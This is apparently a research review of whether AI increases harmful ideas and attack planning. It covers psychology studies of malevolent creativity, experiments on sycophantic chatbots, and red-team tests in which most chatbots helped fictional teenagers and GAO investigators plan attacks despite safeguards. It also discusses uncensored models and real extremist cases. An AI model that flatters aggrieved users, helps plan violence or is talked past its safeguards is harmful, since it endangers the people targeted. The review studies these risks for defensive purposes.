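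### Time, newer models and physical skill

AI often saves time, so how much it seems to help can depend on when a trial ends. If people need ten weeks to finish a project without AI and seven with it, AI will appear to have an enormous effect in an eight-week trial and none in a twelve-week trial. The graders of Anthropic's first crop exercise estimated that the plans teams made in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This is only an estimate, but saving even a fraction of that time could matter for someone who would otherwise give up.

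More time can also help people learn to use AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI users' scores rose over time on most tests, while the control arm's barely changed. Someone with months to prepare might therefore benefit more from Beam than Reflection AI's participants did in five hours.

It is not known whether using several models at once helps. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both allowed it, because a real attacker could do the same, but neither compared it with using one model. A second model might catch the first one's mistakes, but it might also leave a novice with two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them.

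Both laboratory trials used models that are now old. In April 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models' knowledge of biology, found that pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than the experts on all of SecureBio's written knowledge tests. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". It considers the uplift from its less capable Sonnet 5 to be limited, at least for people who couldn't otherwise develop biological weapons.

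Newer models are probably more useful to people who want to plan something dangerous, but we can't tell how much more from the trials, because they tested different tasks and people. RAND's teams planned an attack, Hong and colleagues' volunteers did laboratory work, and Anthropic's participants were mostly trained scientists. A rise in uplift between 2023 and 2026 could come from better models, more skilled users or easier tasks. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would help us tell which explanation is right much better than another written test would.

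Automation may also reduce the need for physical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert on some laboratory automation tasks. If a machine can do the delicate work, written instructions may again be most of what a person needs, and access to the machine would be a more important barrier than manual skill.

Many everyday ways of hurting people don't need a laboratory. A forged letter or a false complaint is complete once written, so the large gains on written tasks may be a better guide to these harms than the small gains on laboratory tasks. A man whose neighbour cheated him probably already knows how to write a nasty letter, but an AI could help him make it look like it came from a lawyer.

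## Grievance, group loyalty and an agreeable AI

Someone who forges a lawyer's letter to a neighbour usually already has a grievance. Without any AI, psychologists have led people to come up with more harmful ideas just by making them feel threatened or rejected. An AI could strengthen such feelings by telling angry people that they are right, or it could calm them down.

### Threats, exclusion and rival groups

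In *Why Social Threat Motivates Malevolent Creativity*, Baas, Roskes and colleagues (2019) had 192 students play versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but a player who cooperates when the other doesn't gets the worst payoff. Some students could lose a lot of money this way, and others only a little. Afterwards, 113 students listed uses for a brick, and the other 79 thought of negotiation tactics. In both tasks, the students with more to lose had more harmful ideas, such as using the brick as a weapon or intimidating the other side.

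Nobody had asked the students for harmful ideas, so they weren't just following instructions. In the negotiation task, the increase came from a stronger motivation to defend themselves and attack, and it appeared mainly among people who enjoy thinking hard. This suggests that harmful ideas aren't only outbursts of anger. But 79 people is a small sample for comparing different kinds of people. In *Social threat unlocks the dark side of creativity, study finds* (2019), Dolan also quotes Baas as saying it is "a big leap" from these tasks to real-world malevolent creativity.

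Rejection can have a similar effect. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues describe an experiment in which randomly chosen participants were socially excluded. They then showed more malevolent creativity in a revenge task than people who had felt included, even though their targets had nothing to do with the exclusion. In another experiment, researchers made some leaders afraid of losing power. The fear made leaders with little sense of responsibility angrier at insubordinate employees, and the anger led to more harmful ideas.

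Another team ran three experiments on threats from a rival group. In the first, a threat made people's harmful ideas more original but did not affect their ordinary creativity. In the second, harmful ideas were more original when people aimed them at the threatening group than at someone unrelated. So people with a grievance may target bystanders, but put more thought into harming those they blame. In the third, symbolic threats, which concern a group's values or way of life, increased the number and originality of harmful ideas. Realistic threats, such as those to a group's safety or wealth, had no clear effect.

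In *Malevolent Creativity as Parochial Altruism*, Nguyen, d'Amato and colleagues (2023) studied parochial altruism, a willingness to take personal risks to harm another group for the sake of one's own. They predicted that people who feel close to their group would show more malevolent creativity, especially if they were hostile to the other group or, without such hostility, if its members provoked them. These predictions held only in part among 307 undergraduates. Group loyalty combined with a reason to attack is therefore a plausible cause of harmful ideas, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for threat. NCITE originally planned to vary group identity in an AI experiment, which would have tested this further.

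### Excuses and ways of framing a problem

People also differ in how readily they think of harming others. In the studies that Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues review, people who are aggressive or impulsive, control their anger poorly, or were abused or neglected as children tend to show more malevolent creativity. Traits such as psychopathy are clearly linked to how often people report having harmful ideas, but much less to how original their ideas are in tests.

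In the two laboratory experiments in *Creativity for Deliberate Harm*, cues in the situation also predicted malevolent creativity, even after the researchers accounted for personality and cognitive ability.

Moral disengagement is the tendency to excuse harm to others, for example by blaming the victim, playing down the damage or shifting responsibility. Segatta, Pozzoli and Agnoli (2025), in *Moral Disengagement as a Main Component of Malevolent Creative Potential*, measured it in 190 people, mostly young women at an Italian university. They asked participants to suggest ways to take revenge on the neighbour who won't pay and on a friend who breaks their laptop. Participants also solved two harmless problems, including how to reach a dictionary on a high shelf without a ladder.

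People with higher moral disengagement, meaning they excused harm more readily, also reported more malevolent creativity in daily life (a correlation of 0.52). They had more original revenge ideas (0.42) and, to a lesser extent, more original solutions to the harmless problems (0.27). The more harmful revenge ideas also tended to be more original among people with average or high moral disengagement, but there was no clear link among those with low moral disengagement.

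One interpretation is that people who don't feel guilty can put their full creativity into revenge. But the researchers didn't change anyone's moral disengagement, and participants answered the questionnaire between two rounds of tasks, so inventing revenge may have led some of them to excuse it. Originality averaged only 1.2 on a five-point scale in the revenge tasks, so a few unusually inventive people could have strongly influenced the results.

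Someone who asks "How can I get my money?" will have different ideas from someone who asks "How can I get back at him?" *Cognitive underpinnings of malevolent creativity* (Linnell and Reiter-Palmon, 2026) examines how such framing relates to harmful ideas. Its main analysis covered 155 working adults, who imagined being a data scientist whose manager treated them unfairly. They first restated the problem in as many ways as they could, then suggested creative solutions. The researchers didn't ask for harmful ideas, and they told participants not to use chatbots.

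The researchers thought that looking at a problem in several ways might either help people find a constructive solution or lead them to consider revenge. The results fit the second possibility better. People who restated the problem more often had more original ideas (a standardised coefficient of 0.41), but also more harmful ones (0.29). The coefficient of 0.29 means that, after adjusting for other factors, people one standard deviation higher in restatements were about 0.29 standard deviations higher in harmful ideas. People who cared more about making a good impression gave fewer harmful ideas.

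The study can't show that restating a problem causes harmful ideas, since people who already wanted revenge may have been more motivated to think about the problem. Only 13 of the 155 people had an idea that was both harmful and original. Another 150 people read about an overworked nurse, and the link between restating the problem and harmful ideas was weaker there (0.14) and not statistically significant. The raters struggled to rate ideas for this scenario because a walkout, for example, could harm patients or force the hospital to improve. The gap between 0.29 and 0.14 is small enough to be due to chance, so the nurse scenario neither confirms the first result nor clearly contradicts it.

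### When people expect to act

Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues surveyed 160 people about acting on revenge ideas. Participants invented revenge for two provocations, then rated how likely they would be to act on it in each of ten circumstances, from 1 (very likely not to act) to 5 (very likely to act). The full results are in the *Supplementary Materials* to their review.

| Circumstance | Average rating |
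|---|---|
| The wrongdoer also affects my family and friends | 4.11 |
| The wrongdoer shows no remorse | 3.71 |
| I want to restore justice | 3.42 |
| I lose money | 3.05 |
| I am sure there will be no negative consequences for me | 3.03 |
| It depends on how angry I am at the time | 3.02 |
| My pride is hurt | 2.99 |
| Other people witness the situation | 2.61 |
| The person is not close to me | 2.54 |
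| My entire worldview changes | 2.43 |

The three highest ratings all concern loyalty or justice. Losing money, hurt pride and the chance to escape punishment received ratings near the middle of the scale. If people accurately predict their own behavior, someone who believes he is defending his family is more dangerous than someone who has only lost money.

The low rating for worldview and the finding that symbolic threats increase harmful ideas could both be right, although they seem to conflict. The worldview item is about a changed worldview rather than an attack on one's values. The ratings also concern acting on ideas, whereas the experiments on group threats measured having them.

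Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues tentatively suggest that different people act for different reasons. People who did well on the revenge test were somewhat more likely to expect to act when they wanted justice or were not close to the target. Aggressive and narcissistic people were more likely to expect to act when there were witnesses or their pride was hurt. But all the correlations are small, and all three groups were more likely to expect to act if they were sure of avoiding consequences (correlations of 0.17 to 0.23), so the groups do not differ very clearly.

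An AI could affect several of these circumstances by what it says about a dispute. Suppose the helper complains that his neighbour owes him money. The AI might point out that the helper's children will also go without, that the neighbour has never apologised, or that nobody would trace an anonymous complaint. Based on the table, the first two remarks should increase his willingness to act more than the third. This is only a prediction, since the participants in the forecasting study did not use an AI and never had to act.

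### What a flattering AI does

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter their users and agree with them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, each by someone other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. In another test, the models responded to statements about potentially harmful actions, and 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the statement.

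The endorsements could be subtle. In an example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The tests ran in 2025 on models that are now old, so current models may flatter people less.

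In the pilot study in which 21 students rated hostile acts, average endorsement was low for both creative revenge (1.95 on a scale from 1 to 6) and ordinary revenge (1.84). We can't compare these ratings directly with the models' endorsement rates, but they suggest that an agreeable AI could offer approval that people wouldn't easily get elsewhere, even from friends.

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined being in a dispute and read an AI reply that called them either right or wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

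After the live conversations, the flattered group felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also less willing to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour, by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75). The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 2.07 and 1.34 points. Even so, participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Stanford University reports that participants considered both versions equally objective.

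The final version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people. According to The Decoder, the effect persisted when the AI used a neutral, machine-like tone and when the researchers told people the reply came from an AI.

But the live experiment didn't include a neutral AI or a group without AI, so the difference between the groups could mean that flattery made people more stubborn, that criticism made them more apologetic, or both. This matters for revenge because, if criticism caused most of the difference, people may behave much the same with a flattering AI as without one.

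### Comparing flattery with a neutral AI

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with one that neither agreed nor disagreed with its user. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less.

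Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring hostile beliefs. If the researchers divided people evenly between the two versions, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, so a large effect on blame is unlikely, at least after one conversation.

The same team also had 1,364 people either talk to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI over three weeks, or use no AI. Those with the flattering AI felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. This suggests that criticism caused at least part of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. Flattery may still have contributed, though, because certainty and willingness to apologise are different outcomes.

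Flattery could also work more slowly, by making people less likely to talk to a friend who would object. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an AI and then imagined discussing it with someone they trusted. Those who had talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (*d* = 0.26). By the end of the three weeks, people who used the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral AI, although they spent as much time with others.

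These effects are small, but a friend's objection may be the last thing that stops a harmful plan. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues suggest that such plans may go ahead more because nobody objects than because others support them. An AI could then make revenge more likely without endorsing it, if the user talks to it instead of to someone who would have objected.

Warning people about the flattery doesn't seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with a statement about harm to relationships and well-being. Both groups trusted the AI less than people who saw no warning did, but neither warning significantly changed how right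 people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest benefit that mattered. For the two warnings about flattery, three of the four confidence intervals on these outcomes include a benefit at least that large, so a small benefit is still possible. The experiment is also not a replication of the earlier one, because every participant got the flattering AI.

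There seems to be no direct replication of Cheng and colleagues' experiments yet. Some of the same researchers worked on the two follow-ups, and all the conversations used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An independent team should repeat the live experiment with a newer model and add a neutral AI and a group without AI.

None of these outcomes is a desire to hurt someone. A person who refuses to apologise for leaving a friend out of a party may not want to harm her. Cheng and colleagues also chose fairly mild conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault. The helper's dispute is different because he has good reason to think he is the victim. An AI can truthfully tell him that he is right, but it matters whether it also agrees that the neighbour deserves to suffer.

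### Could an AI calm people down?

Anger makes harmful ideas more likely, so an AI that reduces anger should make them less likely. In *Failure to reappraise* (Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues, 2021), people with more malevolent creativity were worse at thinking of other ways to interpret events that angered them. An AI might suggest such interpretations, for example that a neighbour who hasn't paid what he owes has lost his job and is too ashamed to say so. But the study didn't involve AI, and the link it found doesn't show that giving people these interpretations would reduce their harmful ideas.

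Looking at a problem differently doesn't always help. Linnell and Reiter-Palmon's participants had more harmful ideas when they found more ways to state the problem. But they were looking for new goals, whereas someone who reinterprets an insult changes what the insult means. An AI that asks "What else could you do about this?" may therefore have a very different effect from one that asks "Why else might he have done it?"

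Cheng and colleagues' critical AI left people more willing to repair a conflict than the flattering one did. In an exploratory analysis, the critical AI also mentioned the other person and their perspective more often. But telling people that they behaved badly could make them feel guilty rather than calm, and it may backfire with someone who has really been cheated.

People may also avoid an AI that challenges them. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, which they said understood them best. Developers could make the default model less flattering instead of leaving the choice to users. Stanford University reports that even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

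Flattery might calm some people. In the three-week study, people felt better after talking to the flattering AI than to the other two. If feeling understood reduces the helper's anger, he may think of fewer ways to hurt his neighbour, even if he is more convinced that the neighbour deserves it. These two effects could partly cancel out, so we can't infer how a flattering AI affects revenge ideas from its effect on apologies. NCITE's planned experiment on AI personality, which varies agreeableness, could help show how flattery affects revenge ideas if it measures anger as well as ideas.

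### Why the effects can't simply be added

Only some predictions about AI and provocation rest on experiments with AI.

| AI and provocation | Result or prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI instead of a notebook, after a threat from a rival team | Less harmful pranks | Experiment by Theobald and colleagues |
| Flattering instead of critical AI, in a real conflict | Less willingness to repair the conflict | Experiment by Cheng and colleagues |
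| Flattering instead of neutral AI, in a conflict | No clear change in blame or perspective-taking | Experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Flattering AI, after someone has cheated the user | More harmful ideas | Prediction from studies of moral disengagement and apologies |
| AI that stresses harm to the user's family or group | More willingness to act | Prediction from people's forecasts |
| AI that helps people reinterpret an insult | Fewer harmful ideas | Prediction from a study of anger without AI |

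In the three experiments, everyone faced a threat or a conflict, and only the AI differed. The experiments on threat and exclusion varied the provocation and used no AI. The two kinds of results can be added together only if the AI affects threatened people exactly as it affects calm ones, which means that the change in uplift is zero. In that case, if a threat raises harm ratings by 0.4 points and a flattering AI raises them by 0.3 (invented numbers), a threatened person with a flattering AI should end up 0.7 points higher.

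There are good reasons to doubt that. If both the threat and the flattery work by making people feel justified, someone who is already furious may feel so justified that flattery adds little, and the total could be 0.5 instead of 0.7. The total could also be higher than 0.7, because an AI that agrees with a calm person that something was a misunderstanding may also agree with a furious person that the neighbour deserves to suffer. Or the furious person might ask for harm so openly that the AI refuses, in which case having the AI could make his ideas less harmful.

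The effect of one threat can depend on another. *The Effect of Infectious Disease Threat on Malevolent Creativity* describes an experiment in which people first thought about either infectious disease or natural disasters, then saw either a normal face or one with a birthmark, which people may associate with disease. Neither the topic nor the face had a clear overall effect on the number of harmful ideas. But among people who had thought about disease, those who saw the birthmark had more harmful ideas (p = 0.014), while the face made no clear difference among those who had thought about disasters (p = 0.53). The interaction test gave p = 0.03, which is only moderate evidence, especially since the researchers tested several outcomes. Still, someone who had studied each cue separately could easily have concluded that neither mattered.

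Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that clearly changed the effect of flattery. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues tested traits including agreeableness and prior trust in AI advice, and also found none that clearly did. This is some evidence that flattery affects different people similarly. But differences between people are hard to detect, and a person's usual agreeableness may matter less than how angry they are at the moment.

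The studies also measured different things. Baas and colleagues counted harmful uses for a brick, while Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they should apologise. An increase in one and a decrease in the other can't be meaningfully added together, even if the same hostility causes both. Outside experiments, people choose which AI they talk to. If angry people are especially likely to choose a flattering one, they will encounter flattery more often than participants assigned to an AI at random.

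## Refusals, uncensored models and recorded cases

An AI may also refuse to help an angry person. If an angry man asks a chatbot how to ruin his neighbour's life and it suggests nothing, he is left with the ideas he already had. Withholding content matters most when someone has run out of ideas or lacks a fact, and only if he doesn't get it elsewhere.

The chatbot could also redirect him, for example by offering to draft a formal demand for the money. He would then be trying to get the money rather than revenge, so redirection could prevent harmful ideas even in someone who thinks of them easily. Companies are trying this with more dangerous users. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a paper by Broekaert and Clarke for the American think tank the Hudson Institute, describes a service that the start-up Throughline announced for OpenAI in April 2026. The service offers support from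 humans and chatbots to users who show signs of radicalisation.

A refusal also signals disapproval, as a friend's objection does, and that disapproval may have some effect. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to repair a conflict after an AI criticised their behaviour than after it flattered them. But a short standard refusal is much weaker than a conversation, and someone who feels wronged may find it insulting.

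Any of these mechanisms could explain why Hunter and Elson found that a constrained tool suppressed harmful ideas. To tell them apart, researchers could give some people a bare refusal, others a refusal with a constructive alternative, and others a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request. Everyone would then think of revenge ideas without the chatbot.

Tests of public chatbots mostly measure withholding.

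### Ten chatbots and two fictional teenagers

In late 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, had testers pose as teenagers planning violence. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that they used the default free versions of ten chatbots between 5 November and 11 December, posing as one teenager in the United States and one in Ireland. Both personas were 13-year-old boys, according to *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, and the 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The testers first asked questions that suggested mental distress, then asked for the locations of targets and advice on weapons.

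Eight of the ten chatbots helped, including Perplexity, which gave actionable help in every test, Meta AI (97%) and DeepSeek (96%). ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Replika gave it in most tests. Snapchat's My AI refused in 54% of exchanges, and Anthropic's Claude refused in 68%.

CCDH also recorded whether the chatbots discouraged the boys from violence. Only Claude did so reliably, in 76% of tests. If Claude's refusal and discouragement rates count the same replies, it discouraged violence without refusing at least 8% of the time. Character.AI encouraged attacks in several exchanges. None of the others explicitly encouraged violence, so they mostly offered help with planning rather than endorsement.

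A refusal does little good if the user then asks another chatbot. If Claude and My AI refused independently, both would refuse the same request about 37% of the time (0.68 × 0.54), and someone who then tried Perplexity would probably get help. Refusals are therefore more likely to stop an impulsive teenager than a determined one.

OpenAI said that the testers had used adversarial tactics designed to get around its safeguards, and that it constantly refines its models. "Adversarial" seems a poor description of testers who voiced distress and then asked for what they wanted. Google said it had since given Gemini stricter filters for content involving minors and violence. Character.AI said it had introduced a system of safety strikes and restricted access for under-18s.

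Meta objected that simulated conversations don't reflect how real people use its chatbot. The test can't show how often teenagers ask such questions, but it shows what kind of answers they could have received. Because the boys in the conversations already had a violent aim, the results provide little evidence about whether chatbots give people harmful ideas.

### Two rounds of a terrorism benchmark

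Tech Against Terrorism, whose benchmark CTC Sentinel also covered, based its requests on "real terrorist use cases". By July 2026 it had sent more than 2,300 of them to 27 models. Prior (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Emerge As New Terror Planning Tools For Al-Qaeda* that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" results. A simple change in how the testers framed the same requests raised this to 42%.

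*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, October 2026) describes the result as a third of the models giving helpful answers. But Prior's 32% is a share of requests, and CTC Sentinel's "almost a third" is a share of responses. A third of responses could be helpful because a few models almost always help, or because all of them help some of the time. In the first case, fixing those few models would solve most of the problem.

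In October, the organisation published results for more than 130 models, and three in five failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The testers began some requests by saying plainly that they were terrorists who wanted to cause mass harm.

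This standard is strict. A model that gives a complete answer to only 1% of mass-casualty requests has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 requests, and so failing, if its answers are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The standard is reasonable because one complete answer could be enough for an attacker, but most of the models that failed may still refuse nearly everything.

The two rounds also measure different things. The 32% in July is a share of requests and the 60% in October is a share of models, so the increase doesn't show that AI became less safe. Counting models also gives one with hardly any users the same weight as ChatGPT.

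### Four covert tests by the US government

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to investigate malicious uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, publicly released in November, describes the results. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to an attack with explosives and two to an attack on the electrical grid. It didn't disclose which platform produced which plan.

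Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible terror plans, each in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards responded, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got around them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would work and that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

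This test comes closer to idea generation than the other two. GAO chose the type of attack, but the platforms suggested specific targets, and three platforms also suggested when to strike. The investigators might have thought of similar targets on their own, so the test doesn't show that AI improved their ideas.

Walsh also described a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company's representatives said about a third of the prompts had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections. Yet GAO still got the information it wanted. A benchmark that judges each reply separately might have rated this platform quite safe, even though a persistent user could get a harmful plan from the conversation as a whole.

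ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the experiment only once with each platform. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 100%. The test proves that skilled investigators can get such plans, but not that they usually can or that an ordinary angry person could.

Some safeguards reacted too late. One platform locked GAO's account only after providing the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Another deleted parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake.

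All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the test. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, which it said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. Anthropic said it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. It also disputed GAO's comparison between the models. The test can't show which model is safest, because GAO made one attempt per platform and used two different scenarios.

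### Would a search engine have done the same?

The companies also objected that GAO had no control group to show whether its investigators could have found the same material with a search engine. They are right, and the other two tests also lacked a control group. All three therefore measure whether models comply with harmful requests, but can't show how much more users can do with a model than without one.

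GAO says the information wasn't new. It argues that AI turned the information into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months, but it didn't time anyone working without AI. It could have given other investigators the same task with only a search engine, then asked experts to judge the plans without knowing who had used AI. With ten teams in each group, such a trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, but if AI cuts the work from weeks to hours, the difference should be large enough to detect.

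Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most of the information. In Prior's article, he argues that AI improves "speed, ease and comprehensiveness" for people who lack time or resources, and compares a chatbot to a coach rather than a manual.

Trials with a proper control arm partly support him. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology problems, even though everyone had internet access. So people often fail to find or understand information available to them. But in Gupta and colleagues' trial, the largest on weapons planning, AI provided material uplift over a search engine for only one of four weapon types. The objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it may hold for many particular plans.

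It is also mostly about information. A search engine can't judge a user's plan, suggest improvements or tell them that their anger is justified. If chatbots increase harm mainly by evaluating or endorsing ideas, whether the same facts can be found online would be irrelevant.

However, a chatbot can do things that make it safer than a list of search results, such as telling a 13-year-old to talk to someone. A chatbot with good safeguards could therefore have negative uplift, leaving people with fewer harmful ideas than a search engine would, even if it sometimes gives a harmful answer.

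### What changes when a model doesn't refuse

On 22 April 2026, Hunter and Elson demonstrated uncensored models to members of Congress. The politicians and NCITE students entered scenarios about attacks, explosives and other violence, and the models gave detailed answers, according to Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one of the models how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Representative Andrew Ogles was struck by how easy most of the tools were to get.

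The demonstration showed that the models comply, but a quick answer may contain little beyond what Garbarino could have guessed. Battafarano doesn't mention anyone checking whether the advice would work.

Removing the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cut its score on Tech Against Terrorism's safety benchmark from 97 out of 100 to about 3, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*. After such changes, models gave detailed answers about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation.

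Removing refusals doesn't give a model new knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so even if it answers every technical question, it may get many of the answers wrong. Broekaert and Clarke note that models people can run on their own computers are often much weaker than the leading commercial ones. They don't find this very reassuring, because weaker models are good enough for many of the tasks terrorists care about.

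Technical knowledge matters even less for revenge ideas, because a small model can suggest plenty of cruel rumours and pranks without it. Uncensored models might therefore increase harmful idea generation more than people's ability to build weapons. This is a guess, but NCITE's comparison of censored and uncensored models could help test it.

That comparison, however, would combine several effects. An uncensored model supplies content, is less likely to redirect the user or express disapproval, and sometimes has the cheerful personality that worries Hunter. If its users have more harmful ideas, researchers would still need to find out whether the users copied them from the model or felt freer to think of their own.

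Running a model at home also prevents a company from monitoring the conversation. Broekaert and Clarke found a user on an Islamic State chat server who recommended local models because companies such as OpenAI might report users to the authorities. Another user endorsed them for privacy and security. Some extremists therefore seem to worry about monitoring as well as refusals, and better refusals alone wouldn't change how much monitoring deters them from using commercial chatbots.

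### What attackers used AI for

ICCT counts at least eleven plots since the start of 2025 in which European and North American extremists used generative AI. Its review covers twelve violent plots in which chatbots provided support, and leaves out propaganda to focus on how people prepare attacks. In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly with AI.

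A count of such plots can't show that AI caused any of them. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used one too. If half of all young people regularly ask chatbots for information, we should expect about half of young attackers to have done so, even if chatbots have no effect on violence.

*Examining the Malign Use of AI* (Elson, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), an NCITE case review, compares ten recent cases involving chatbots, AI-generated media and AI-assisted weapons. It concludes that generative AI has made it much easier to produce propaganda and weapons and to manipulate people into giving up information or access. It also finds that deepfakes disproportionately target women and public figures.

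AI probably affects the outcome more directly in cases like these than in a bombing, because a fake image can do harm as soon as someone posts it. But the researchers asked why AI had worked in each case, so their review is weak evidence of how often AI fails.

Individual cases give a better idea of when people turned to AI. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) covers one of them, the explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi.

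| Case | What they used AI for | Did it refuse? | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 16-year-old in Finland, 2025 | Researching a stabbing for nearly four months | Unclear | He injured three classmates | SOFX |
| An 18-year-old in Vienna, 2025 | Describing violent fantasies and asking about explosives | Unclear | Police arrested him but found no imminent plot | Broekaert and Clarke |
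| An al-Qaeda-aligned cell in India, 2025 | Researching bomb-making | Unclear | A deadly explosion followed | McElroy |
| Users in Yemen, disclosed in 2026 | Trying to build missiles | Unclear | They failed | ABC News |
| Boko Haram in Nigeria, 2026 study | Improving explosives and attack skills | Safeguards did not stop them | Militants said they used AI a lot | ICCT |

In most of these cases, people seem to have used AI to learn how to carry out violence they already had in mind. The Vienna case comes closest to idea generation, because the teenager's conversations with ChatGPT were full of fantasies about attacks. But he may have had those fantasies before he typed them.

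Broekaert and Clarke saw a similar pattern among Islamic State supporters online. In the few discussions of attack planning they found, supporters mostly used AI to break complicated material into practical steps. Supporters also talked about possible uses more often than they showed evidence of actual use.

It is even harder to tell whether AI changed what happened. A stabbing requires little technical knowledge, and the Finnish teenager spent months preparing, so he may not have needed the speed that GAO and Hadley worry about. He could still have gained confidence from the conversations. Investigators could learn more by recording when a suspect first had the idea, what the chatbot refused, and whether he followed its advice.

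The best evidence that AI improves attacks comes from a 2026 Cambridge University study based on interviews with Boko Haram militants. ICCT reports that the militants used chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful and to improve their tactics. According to Prior, they used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, partly to hide their activities better. The study also found that jihadist groups give their regional branches training and guidelines on AI.

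An armed group is much better placed than a lone teenager to benefit from AI because its members have weapons, experience and opportunities to test advice. This fits research on biological weapons suggesting that people with some training may gain more than beginners. Militants may exaggerate their abilities in interviews, so comparing attacks before and after a group adopted chatbots would provide stronger evidence. However, attacks also change for other reasons, such as pressure from the army.

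A group can become less dangerous when it loses expertise. Broekaert and Clarke describe how Islamic State's vehicle bombs became worse towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A chatbot that could replace even part of the experience such engineers gain through trial and error could have a large effect. The small gains in laboratory trials suggest that replacing that experience is difficult, but those trials tested beginners, not experienced fighters.

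### A growing threat with little visible effect

People who study extremism agree that extremists are using AI more. The publication Militant Wire noted a rise in 2025 in cases where extremists used AI to plan, research or prepare attacks. Prior reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, saw extremists on Telegram sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Since June 2025, Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan has advised its supporters to use AI.

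Early failures don't necessarily mean the risk will stay low. Broekaert and Clarke argue that terrorists usually begin using a technology with flawed experiments, then improve before achieving a breakthrough. They consider it almost certain that more attackers inspired by Islamic State will ask chatbots for personal advice. They also point out that small time savings on routine tasks can add up, leaving people more time to plan attacks.

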